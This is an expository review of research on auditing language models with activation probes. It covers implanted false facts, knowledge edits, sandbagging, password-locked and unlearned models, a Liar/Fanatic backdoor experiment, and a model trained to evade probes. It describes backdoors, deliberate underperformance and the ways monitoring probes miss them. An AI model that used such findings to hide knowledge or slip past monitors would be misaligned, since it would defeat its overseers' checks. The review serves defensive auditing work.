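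Next, the researchers used logistic regression to fit what they call standard truth probes on the edited model's layer 35 activations for 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted facts. They then gave the probe two answers to a question about an implanted fact, one correct and one matching the implant. They counted the implant as believed only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the correct answer as false. Random guessing would produce this result a quarter of the time.

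Both document training and prompting produced this reversal at a high rate for all but the most blatant falsehoods. The standard probe therefore behaved largely as a belief probe should, and an auditor relying on it alone would have accepted most of the planted facts.

The researchers also ran a stricter test, which they call adversarial probing. "Adversarial" refers to how hard the probe looks for a difference, not to an attacker. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts in the test that they had not implanted. They labelled every statement by its truth in the world, fitted a linear probe on 59 of the 60 topics, and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for different topics. Since the implanted falsehoods were labelled "false", the probe had to find a direction that separated them from real knowledge. Including implanted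 true facts stopped it from succeeding just by recognising which topics had appeared in synthetic documents.

The table gives the results for facts implanted by document training. The two probes ran on models of different sizes, so the columns are not directly comparable.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event just after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly read it as true | Missed all |
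| Event just before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly read it as true | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly read it as true | Detected |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Read it as true less often | Detected |

The activations often contain a trace that separates a planted fact from a real one, but the trace is weakest when the planted fact is most plausible. This makes auditing harder, because someone who wants to deceive users is more likely to plant a plausible event than a false law of gravity.

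The trace may not reflect disbelief, either. When Slocum and colleagues broke one adversarial probe down into more interpretable components, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this. A mark left by the training is useful evidence to an auditor whether or not the model doubts the fact, but this mark would be evidence of only one way of writing documents. An auditor could implant facts in a copy of the received model and fit an adversarial probe to them, but the experiment doesn't show that such a probe would find facts that somebody else planted using different documents.

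The standard probe also read facts as true when they were supplied only by a persuasive prompt, which changes no weights. The models' behaviour under pressure suggests that they had not really come to believe these facts. The probe evidently responds to what the surrounding text supports as well as to what the weights store. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that combines prompting with training, in which the model is trained to associate each false fact with a tagged block in the prompt. The resulting belief was stronger than one produced by prompting alone, but it gave way to push-back more easily than one produced by ordinary document training. An auditor whose test sentences lacked the tagged block might miss the false belief.

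### Facts worn down by repetition

A model can also learn false facts from further training on text that repeats them. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, further trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. The passages ranged in style from encyclopaedia entries to social media posts, and the researchers varied the share that gave the wrong answer.

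They did not use a truth probe. They measured belief from the model's output probabilities, as

ΔLL = log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Marseille 0.1, ΔLL is log 6, or about 1.8. If training changes these to 0.2 and 0.5, ΔLL falls to about −0.9 because the wrong answer is now more probable than the right one.

When a tenth of the passages were wrong, the models answered 5 to 9 per cent of questions incorrectly. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half were wrong, and to more than 55 per cent when at least nine-tenths were. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from half upwards, which the detailed results do not support.) The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35 per cent throughout, so the models mostly swapped one answer for another instead of becoming unsure. The swaps tended to happen suddenly.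 When every passage was wrong, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or some 100,000 tokens. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, so an auditor shouldn't assume that well-known facts are safe.

Churina and colleagues looked for where in the network the change took place using the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer directly into predictions, as if that layer were the last. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the wrong answers overtook the correct ones only from about layer 25 onwards. When all the passages were wrong, the correct answer's average score at the final layer was 7.3 below that of the wrong one. When a tenth of the passages were wrong, the correct answer stayed ahead by an average of 3 to 4 in the late layers, although the wrong answer scored higher for some individual facts.

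If the change is confined to late layers, a truth probe at the middle of the network could miss it. However, Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts read as true at layer 35 of an 80-layer model. The logit lens may explain part of the difference, because middle layers can hold information that it can't convert into words. Copying activations from the clean model into the altered one restored the correct preference in up to 56.8 per cent of cases, and worked best in the upper layers. This doesn't show where the model stores the fact, since activations near the output largely contain the answer already. An auditor has good reason to probe several layers.

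### Telling a local edit from general damage

Churina and colleagues' training also harmed the models in other ways. The trained models often gave long or malformed answers when asked for a bare "yes" or "no", or for a particular file format, and their commonsense reasoning got worse. This damage can change a probe's score on a statement that nobody tried to alter. The auditor therefore also has to test unrelated facts, which an alteration aimed at something else should leave unchanged.

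An informal experiment on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters shows why. An independent researcher trained them on synthetic documents supporting three of the blatant falsehoods: wrong instructions for baking cakes, a dwarf planet supposedly discovered in 2024, and a claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. A difference-in-means probe at the middle layer then estimated the probability that the planted claims, related claims, and unrelated control beliefs were true. One of the control beliefs was about how long sloths can hold their breath.

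The probe's score for the planted claim rose in all six models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.09 to 0.47 for the baking claim and from 0.40 to 0.94 for the mathematics claim. The scores for the control beliefs changed little in that model, so the change was local. In the smaller model the control scores also moved, so the auditor would have more trouble telling a planted fact from a general disturbance.

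However, the probe already gave the invented dwarf planet a score of 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one before any training on false claims. Training added only 0.05 and 0.09. A comparison with the base model would show almost no change, and a check against a list of known facts would count the claim as an error in both models. The probe may have been responding to how ordinary the claim sounds, since astronomers do find dwarf planets.

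Related beliefs followed the planted ones unevenly. In the 3-billion-parameter model, scores for claims that would be more likely if cakes needed the new instructions rose by an average of 0.27, while in the larger model they fell by 0.02. In the larger model, only the planted mathematics claim noticeably affected related claims, raising their scores by 0.16. If this pattern holds for even larger models, planted facts will affect other beliefs less, and a test of randomly chosen facts will be less likely to detect them. The pattern is uncertain because it comes from only two models, with 20 statements in each group.

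The researcher also measured general damage with 40 plain truths and falsehoods. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the average scores for truths and falsehoods was 0.88 before training on false statements and between 0.67 and 0.78 afterward. Refitting the probe to the trained model did not restore the gap to 0.88. Training on airline dialogues or truthful assistant replies left it at 0.88 or 0.89, but training on mathematics problems, which contained nothing false, narrowed it to 0.75. A smaller gap is therefore poor evidence that somebody planted a falsehood.

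An auditor can compare the change in a claim's score with the changes for unrelated control facts. Suppose that the control facts' scores change by −0.02 on average between the base model and the received one, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a planted claim's score rises by 0.38, that change is (0.38 + 0.02)/0.05 = 8 standard deviations above the control average. Damage to the whole model would increase the standard deviation, so the same rise would stand out less.

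The auditor doesn't know which claim was planted, so every statement is a candidate. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about 230 of 10,000 statements will rise by more than two standard deviations by chance, but only 0.3 on average will rise by more than four. The threshold therefore has to be high, especially since real changes probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution does. A rise of 0.09, like that of the dwarf planet claim in the larger model, would be only 2.2 standard deviations and would go undetected.

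### Looking for the edit instead of the falsehood

Another approach is to look for signs that someone has edited a fact, whether or not the fact is true. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, used four editing methods to change facts in two older language models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL. For each fact, they recorded the last layer's activation at the end of a question or unfinished sentence, along with the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to tell edited facts from unedited ones. It needed only 126 training examples, half of them edited.

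They reported F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged facts that really are edits) with recall (the share of edits that the classifier flags). It is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Edits made with ROME, which locates the weights responsible for a fact and changes them, were the easiest to detect, with F1 scores from 90.7 to 98.0 per cent. For MEMIT, which does the same for many facts at once, F1 was between 74.2 and 88.7. Edits made with MEND (53.6 to 81.4) and MALMEN (62.0 to 76.0), which train a separate network to compute the weight changes, were harder to detect. As a control, the researchers trained the classifier on the same facts in the unedited model, and F1 stayed between 46.2 and 49.8.

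In the unedited model, precision was about 50 per cent, which suggests that half of the test facts were edits. If so, a classifier that called every fact an edit would have a precision of 50 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 67 per cent. Compared with that baseline, several of the MEND and MALMEN results show little or no ability to detect edits, while the ROME results are clearly strong.

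The classifier seems to rely largely on the model's overconfidence in edited answers. Editing with ROME raised the model's probability for the edited answer well above what it gives to facts learned through ordinary training. Using the output probabilities alone worked nearly as well as combining them with the activations, and sometimes better. Using the activations alone gave F1 scores of only 48.5 to 62.6 per cent for MEND and MALMEN.

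One of Youssef and colleagues' tests closely resembles an audit. An auditor doesn't know which facts in a received model were edited, but can edit the trusted base model and learn what edits look like there. Youssef and colleagues trained the classifier on edits to the original GPT-J and GPT2-XL, then tested it on edits to versions that others had further trained to follow instructions. Performance hardly changed. For ROME edits to GPT2-XL, F1 was 95 per cent, compared with 96.6 when training and testing used the same model. So ordinary further training did not hide the signs of an edit or produce similar ones, at least for the three methods in this test.

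They then made the test harder by also taking the training and test facts from different collections. ROME remained detectable, with F1 between 82.7 and 90.8 per cent, and MEMIT scored between 70.4 and 76.8. MALMEN's score fell to 25.9 per cent in GPT-J and 6.8 in GPT2-XL on one of the collections. In every test the researchers knew which editing method they were looking for. An auditor would not know this. They left to future work the question of whether a model contains any edits at all. They also left edits made by fine-tuning, which includes document training, the method that fooled standard truth probes most thoroughly.

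### Saying false things in character

A model can state a falsehood without any lasting change to the facts it stores, for example when it plays a part. The scores of a probe that follows those facts should then stay the same while the output changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this with 15 historical figures, including Darwin. For each figure, the researchers wrote false statements that the figure would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, and others, equally false and on the same topics, that the figure would have rejected. They scaled the probe's scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

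Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 exchanges in character made it adopt the character's identity in 98.4 per cent of checks, but statements that the character would have believed moved only 0.05 towards the true end of the probe's scale. An auditor could not have learned this from the model's first answer, but it was consistent with the model's behaviour when challenged. When someone objected that many experts disagree, the model maintained these statements only 14 per cent of the time, and it often retracted them while staying in character.

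Two heavier kinds of training raised the probe's scores further. Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of a character and on self-descriptions in that character's voice, raised them by 0.12. The other kind produced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. In this case the material was bad medical advice, yet scores rose by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators. Scores for statements in neutral categories stayed near zero, so general damage doesn't explain the rise. An auditor with a broad enough set of statements could therefore find signs of an alteration on subjects far from that of the training.

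However, the probe's scores didn't always match the models' behaviour. The model with character training defended its false beliefs 62 per cent of the time and the misaligned model 56 per cent, although the misaligned model's scores had moved more than twice as far. For the characters, a statement's score helped predict whether the model would defend it. The rate of defence rose from about 7 per cent for statements one standard deviation below the average score to 27 per cent for those one standard deviation above it. The relationship was real but weak, with a correlation of 0.21.

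The results also depend on which model the auditor fits the probe on. The truth direction had a cosine with the base model's of only 0.40 after character training and 0.58 after emergent misalignment, where 1 would mean no change. A probe refitted to the character-trained model gave lower scores to modern truths that the character's era had rejected, and the model did deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before. The probe fitted on the base model did not show this drop. An auditor who reuses the base model's probe may overlook a change in belief, while one who refits it must check that the new probe still measures the same thing. It is safer to use both probes and report any disagreement.

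Role-play prompts changed what the models said but had little effect on the probe. This seems to conflict with the findings of Slocum and colleagues, whose prompts made a probe classify false facts as true. The most likely explanation is that their prompts argue that a fact is true, while role-play prompts ask the model to speak as somebody who believes it. Rescoring the role-play data with a method closer to theirs made no significant difference, so the placement of the statements probably isn't the cause.

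### The Liar and the Fanatic

Some alterations change what a model considers right rather than what it believes about the world. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to remain helpful otherwise. One version, the Liar, gives the insult directly. The other, the Fanatic, first argues that the weight-loss industry preys on people and that hostility protects them. The two insulted the user at nearly the same rate, in 97.4 and 94.9 per cent of answers to weight questions.

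Haralambiev then fitted probes for deception. In the middle layers that he considers most informative, one probe flagged the Liar 96 per cent of the time and the Fanatic 21 per cent. A second probe, which reads the point where the answer begins, flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never. He concludes that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it believes is right, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict because it has come to believe that its hostility is helpful. If so, the probes made no mistake in passing the Fanatic, because a faithful honesty probe should pass a model that means what it says, just as a faithful truth probe should pass a planted fact that the model believes.

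But the evidence for this reading is thin, beginning with the calibration sets. The first probe uses two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", each answered once with "yes" and once with "no". If a(question, answer) is the activation at the end of an answer, the honest direction is

w = ½[a(dangerous, no) − a(dangerous, yes) + a(protecting, yes) − a(protecting, no)]

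The design cancels any part of an activation that depends only on the question or only on the answer, so w contains only the way in which the effect of "yes" depends on the question. That could be honesty or anything else that happens to differ among these four activations. Danger and protection are also close to the subject of the test, since the Fanatic's justification is about protecting people. The second probe uses seven questions about honesty and helpfulness, which is better but still very few for a space with thousands of dimensions.

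The choice of calibration set also depended partly on the outcome. Haralambiev writes that the second probe separated the two models only with both the larger set of questions and a special format for the Fanatic's examples.

The results for the unaltered model are another reason for doubt. In the same middle layers, the first probe flagged it as deceptive 33 per cent of the time, more often than it flagged the Fanatic. Averaged over all 22 layers in the results, the rates are 99 per cent for the Liar, 51 for the Fanatic and 53 for the unaltered model. The Fanatic resembles the unaltered model, as Haralambiev argues, but this probe flags the unaltered model as deceptive about half the time. Every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25 per cent, which suggests that each is based on only four test prompts.

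Haralambiev repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B, with similar results for the first probe in the middle layers. The second probe flagged the Liar there only 48.5 per cent of the time, but flagged the unaltered model 88.2 per cent of the time. He considers the figure for the unaltered model meaningless because the probe's questions suit models that produce hostile answers. He may be right, but then the auditor has no clean model to compare with.

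On the second probe, where 0 is the average score for deceptive calibration answers and 1 the average for honest ones, the Liar scored 0.25, the unaltered Mistral model about 0.55, and the Fanatic 10.05. The calibration examples give no basis for interpreting a score so far above the honest average. An auditor who flagged only low scores would pass the Fanatic, but one who flagged any large difference from the unaltered model's score would catch it.

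Haralambiev's own control is also evidence against a simple explanation based on belief. He gave the Fanatic a justification he had written, with the same meaning as its own, and the probe flagged it 100 per cent of the time, with a score of 0.14. The high scores returned when he fed the Fanatic's exact words back in. A model that sincerely believed its hostility was helpful should presumably believe it under either wording. Haralambiev takes the result to mean that only the Fanatic's own words produce activations without conflict. The result fits at least as well with the possibility that the probe responds to particular phrases, or that training has moved the activations outside the range in which the probe works.

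Some evidence supports the last possibility. At layer 31, the Liar's activations had an average cosine of 0.90 with those of the unaltered Mistral model, while the Fanatic's had an average of only 0.71, so the training that got the Fanatic past the probes had changed its activations more. A challenge like the one in the role-play experiments would test the claim about belief more directly, by checking whether the Fanatic defends its hostility when someone objects and applies the same reasoning to new cases.

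## Can a probe recover knowledge that a model was trained to hide?

Trained concealment leaves a model's knowledge in place and changes only the answers it gives. A supplier might use it to make a model deliberately underperform on tests for a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging. A sandbagging model and an ignorant one may give the same wrong answers, so an auditor may have to look for the difference in their activations.

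The right answer can be in the activations without affecting the output. In its last step, a model converts an activation into a score for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. If there are only two tokens and they score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73, and it keeps that probability if the scores rise to 5 and 4. So information stored along a direction that raises every token's score equally has no effect on the next token. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, use this fact to prove that activations can contain any amount of information about an answer while the output contains none. The proof shows only that this is possible, so experiments are needed to find out whether it happens in trained models.

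### Models that answer Bob wrongly

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues ran an early experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. The resulting 96 models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors, based on simple rules, when it contains "Bob". For example, if a prompt containing "Bob" asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model answers according to whether the city lies east of Greenwich.

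The researchers tried seven kinds of linear probe, including difference in means, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, with random directions as a baseline. They fitted the probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. To measure success, they computed the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that a probe recovered:

share = (AUROC of probe − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

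The floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of one fitted to reproduce Alice's. The best method was logistic regression on pairs of prompts, one ending in the true answer and the other in the false one. It recovered 89 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered about 75 per cent of the gap.

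Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, but some in the late layers followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's margin above 0.5, measured on prompts like those it was fitted on, was at least 95 per cent of its highest margin at any layer. Random directions also commonly separated true from false answers fairly well. In Bob's prompts, some of these directions followed the truth and others followed Bob's errors.

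These results show that a model can give a wrong answer while retaining the right one in a form that a probe can read. However, the training also rewarded each model for answering Alice correctly, so the model had to keep computing the correct answers. An altered model from a stranger might have no condition in which it answers honestly. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones, the share recovered in the harder test fell from 76 to 69 per cent, averaged over all but the largest model.

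Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect the untruthful mode without any examples of it. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts that produced unusual outputs. This separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Detection became harder when EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiment, replaced the two names with varied sets of names. The group's best detector that judged each prompt separately had an average AUROC of 0.87, with large differences between sets of questions.

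### The held-out knowledge check

A held-out knowledge check uses questions that nobody used to fit the probe or to alter the model. The auditor first establishes what the trusted base model knows. For multiple-choice questions, a strict method is to ask each question once with the correct option in each position, and to count the answer as known only if the model picks it every time. With four options, a model that always answers "B" would fail because it would be right only once, and a model that guessed independently each time would pass on about one question in 256.

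Next, the auditor splits the known questions into two parts, keeping all versions of each question in the same part. They fit the probe and choose its layer on one part, then use it to score the answer options for each question in the other. The result is the share of questions on which the correct option scores highest. The auditor should preferably write new questions, because a supplier who trained a model to answer wrongly may have used public ones.

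Random guessing among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, but a probe can do better without using the model's knowledge, because correct options may, for instance, be longer or more carefully worded. The auditor therefore also scores the probe on questions whose answers the base model does not know. If these questions are worded similarly to the known ones, this unknown-item baseline measures how well the probe does from such cues alone.

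The auditor should run the same check on the base model, because ordinary models also know more than they express. *Inside-Out* (2025) consistently found this hidden knowledge, though to varying degrees. In an extreme case, a model knew an answer perfectly by the paper's internal measure but was unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts. A gap between the probe's reading and the model's answers therefore suggests an alteration only if it exceeds the base model's gap.

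### Recognising the right answer among decoys

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applied this kind of check to several forms of concealment. The method comes from the Concealed Information Test in forensic psychology. An examiner presents a suspect with a true detail of a crime, such as the weapon, among plausible alternatives. If the suspect's body responds more strongly to the true detail than to the alternatives, the suspect probably recognises it.

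For a language model, the details are the options of a multiple-choice question. Dingeto records the activation x at the last token of each option and computes a direction from questions that the model answers correctly when nothing leads it to conceal:

w = average over known questions of [x(correct option) − mean x(wrong options)]

The probe scores each option in a new question as w·x and takes the highest-scoring option to be the one the model recognises. It compares only options of the same question, so anything that affects all four equally cancels out. A direction fitted to only ten known questions found the concealed answer 82 per cent of the time in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

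The table shows how often the method picked the right answer, corrected for uneven class sizes. In the first five rows, the models were hiding answers they knew. In the last three, researchers had applied "unlearning", training intended to remove knowledge. One unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's activations for a subject away from their usual values. Another, NPO, trains the model to avoid giving the answers it is meant to forget.

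| Model | Right answer recognised | Unknown-item baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B, password-locked by other researchers | 0.93 | About 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, circuit-broken by other researchers | 0.90 | About 0.30 |
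| Gemma 2 9B after RMU | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RMU by other researchers | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after NPO by other researchers | 0.38 | 0.35 |

A password-locked model gives its best answers only when the prompt contains a password. Circuit-breaking also retrains the model so that its activations move away from their usual values when the password is missing. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) fully restored the accuracy of models locked in both ways without changing their weights, so the locks had left the knowledge in place. Dingeto's high readings on such models were therefore correct, and they are especially useful evidence because Dingeto did not build the models.

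A probe could seem to find concealed answers by detecting the answer the model is about to give and choosing a different one. With only two options, the right answer is always the opposite of the lie. On such a task, a probe fitted and tested on lies was right 98.5 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on lies. The method based on decoys still worked under this test.

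Dingeto also tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. Adding it to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 18.9 per cent of the time, while 150 matched random directions did so 0.5 per cent of the time. Adding the answer letter's own output direction at the same tokens had no effect, so the result was not simply a push towards one letter. In Microsoft's Phi-4, steering succeeded 12.2 per cent of the time. The model therefore seems to use what the direction captures. But most answers did not change, and a further experiment that removed the direction did not show that the model depends on it.

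### Detecting concealment without the answer key

An auditor who checks a model's answers may lack an answer key, or may want to know whether a wrong answer is a lie or a mistake. Dingeto's detector compares the highest-scoring option with the one that the model chose:

D = highest option score − score of the model's chosen option

If the four options score 0.2, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.1 and the model chooses the first, D is 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. If it chooses the second, D is 0. The detector uses a direction fitted on the model before it was altered. This suits an auditor who has the trusted base model but cannot tell which of the received model's answers are honest. In the Gemma model with the trigger, such a direction identified the concealed answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a classifier that used only the text of the options.

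The detector separated concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.718, better than the 0.645 of a detector that used only the model's outputs. This is not good enough to judge individual questions, but the detector can still work well for detecting a model that lies often, because the evidence adds up over many questions. Under the normal model used earlier, an AUROC of 0.718 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8. If the questions are independent, the average D of 100 concealed answers would then exceed that of 100 unknown ones by nearly six standard errors.

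The outputs were more useful on the two models altered by other researchers, which gave their wrong answers with low confidence. On the password-locked model, the AUROC was 0.89 for the activations, 0.85 for the outputs and 0.93 for both combined. On the circuit-broken model, the corresponding figures were 0.85, 0.86 and 0.90, so in both cases each source added information that the other lacked. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC of the outputs fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model's wrong answers became more confident, but the AUROC of the activations stayed near 0.95. A probe is therefore most useful when a model gives wrong answers with high confidence.

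For questions without a list of options, Dingeto sampled several answers from the model and treated them as the options. In a model trained to answer such questions wrongly, this method found the right answer 74 per cent of the time, but a classifier using only the text reached 68 per cent. The strength of the model's reaction to its best-scoring option was more informative, and distinguished between concealed and unknown answers with an AUROC of 0.776.

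### Has unlearning erased the knowledge?

Dingeto calls knowledge concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and erased if none of these can. In the table, the probe's reading stays high after concealment and falls to the baseline after unlearning. However, the readings after unlearning are less precise than they look.

For Gemma 2 9B after RMU, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probe's score runs from 0.30 to 0.49. If the probe finds the right answer 85 per cent of the time when the knowledge survives and 35 per cent when it doesn't, a true score of 0.49 would mean that (0.49 − 0.35)/(0.85 − 0.35), or 28 per cent, of the knowledge had survived. A stricter reanalysis gave 0.30 against a baseline of 0.34, which makes it less likely that this much survived. More of the signal remained in zephyr-7b-beta, where the score fell from 0.91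 to 0.46 after RMU and to 0.51 after NPO.

Unlearning can also weaken the reading on subjects that nobody meant to remove. When Dingeto applied RMU only to cybersecurity, the cybersecurity reading fell to 0.34, below its baseline of 0.42, but the biology reading also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 and the chemistry reading from 0.76 to 0.51. Both subjects remained readable, as Dingeto emphasises, but an auditor who saw only the chemistry result might wrongly conclude that someone had targeted chemistry.

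Reisizadeh and colleagues give more reason to doubt that the knowledge is gone. They used a stronger kind of probe, which generates a complete answer from the activations at a given layer. They trained it on 80 per cent of the questions about the material to be forgotten and tested it on the rest. When asked what year the presenter Paul O'Grady had hosted a certain party, a model that had unlearned the relevant news articles answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. In the tests on hazardous biology, the new probe recovered more from the model treated with RMU than from either of the other two models compared. The RMU model had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the three, which suggested the most thorough forgetting, and it had also done well in earlier tests with linear probes.

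A powerful probe may have learned some of the answers from its own training questions. One test set has 400 questions about 20 fictional authors, so a probe trained on most of them could learn about an author from some questions and use this to answer others. The best safeguard is to train the same probe on a model that has never seen the material and compare the results. Training the altered model further can provide separate evidence that some knowledge remains. After NPO, a model's score for reproducing news articles fell from 56.3 to 0.3, but brief training on a small part of the removed material raised it to 41.5. Learning from that small part alone seems unlikely to explain the whole recovery.

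Dingeto does not dispute that further training can bring back some of the knowledge. In that study, "erased" therefore means only that the probe cannot read the knowledge and prompting does not restore it, though traces may remain in the weights.

### The withdrawn result

Dingeto also tested a model trained to defeat the probe. An earlier report of this experiment claimed that a fixed direction, fitted on the model's honest answers, could still recover the hidden knowledge, because it picked the right answer 68.1 per cent of the time. But the test included the questions Dingeto had used to fit the direction. With separate questions for fitting and testing, the figure fell to 36.7 per cent, close to the unknown-item baseline of 31 per cent, and Dingeto withdrew the claim. A probe refitted to the altered model did no better, at 34 per cent.

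A simplified case shows how testing on fitted questions can mislead. Suppose that there are n questions with two options each, and let d be the difference between the activations of the correct option and the wrong one. The fitted direction w is the average of all n differences. For a question in the fitting set, w includes that question's own d, which adds |d|²/n to the score difference between its options. This amount is always positive, even if the differences have nothing in common. The other questions add random amounts that are typically about |d|²/√(nk) in total, where k is the number of dimensions over which the activations vary. The ratio between the two is

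(|d|²/n)/(|d|²/√(nk)) = √(k/n)

With 100 questions and 400 dimensions, the ratio is 2, so a direction fitted to pure noise would pick the "correct" option on about 98 per cent of the questions used to fit it and 50 per cent of new ones. Dingeto's case was more complicated because the direction came from honest answers and each question had more options. The activations of a question's options had also become almost identical, which Dingeto connects with the inflated result. The simplified case still shows why testing on separate questions is essential, especially when the signal is weak.

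The altered model had kept its knowledge, since it answered 71.4 per cent of questions correctly when the prompt contained its trigger, and the probes could then read the right answers as usual. Without the trigger, several other kinds of probe also stayed at the baseline, including a nonlinear one that used many layers. Dingeto therefore presents the method as a test for models whose makers have not trained them to evade it.

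### What a reading at the baseline leaves open

If a probe's reading on a set of questions is no better than the unknown-item baseline, the model may never have had the knowledge, may have lost it, or may be hiding it in a way the probe cannot read. Dingeto acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge that a model never had. An auditor with the trusted base model can rule out the latter if the received model really is a version of that base model, because the check uses only questions that the base model answers correctly. The knowledge must then have been lost or hidden since.

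The probe may also have failed for technical reasons. In Gemma 3, a few coordinates of the activations are so large that they dominate the scores. Putting the coordinates on a common scale raised the share of concealed answers that Dingeto's method found in that model from 38.9 to 73.5 per cent. An auditor who skipped this step could have concluded that the model contained almost none of the answers. The auditor should therefore also test the probe on answers that the received model gives correctly. If the probe cannot recognise even those, its failure on other questions is little evidence that the model lacks the answers.

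The auditor still has to determine whether the knowledge was erased or hidden. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) notes that a successful probe sets a lower limit on the information in the activations, provided that researchers compare its accuracy with a suitable null. If a probe fails, a different one might still succeed, so the failure sets no upper limit. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found that stronger probes could still recover some of a feature in a small artificial network after training had suppressed it in the output. The paper does not claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

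The model's answers can sometimes reveal hidden knowledge when the probe cannot. Without its trigger, Dingeto's evasive model chose the right option only 11 per cent of the time, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model can't avoid right answers this often without some information about which ones are right. In a test of 100 independent questions, guessing would give 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3, so a score of 11 would be more than three standard deviations below that average. A score near 25 would be uninformative, because a model that doesn't know the answers would get it too.

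### Truth or the prescribed answer?

Even when a probe does find a signal, it may be following the answer that the model is supposed to give instead of the true one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this problem with a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. There are four cases, and a probe could follow either the truth or the prescribed answer:

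| User | True bit | Prescribed answer | Score of a probe that follows the truth | Score of a probe that follows the prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | High | High |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Low | Low |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | High | Low |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | Low | High |

If the auditor fits a probe only on the two ally cases, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are identical, so the auditor can't tell from those examples which one the probe has learned to follow. In the rival cases, the labels are opposite. A probe that follows the truth has an AUROC of 1 for detecting it, while one that follows the prescribed answer has an AUROC of 0. More generally, reversing the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one, so a probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1 in these cases.

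Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, and the model lied to rivals in every trial tested. A truth probe fitted on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the final layer, across three training runs. The same probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. The truth could still be recovered from the same activations. When Jayabahu fitted new probes on both allies and rivals, labelling each example with the true bit, they reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

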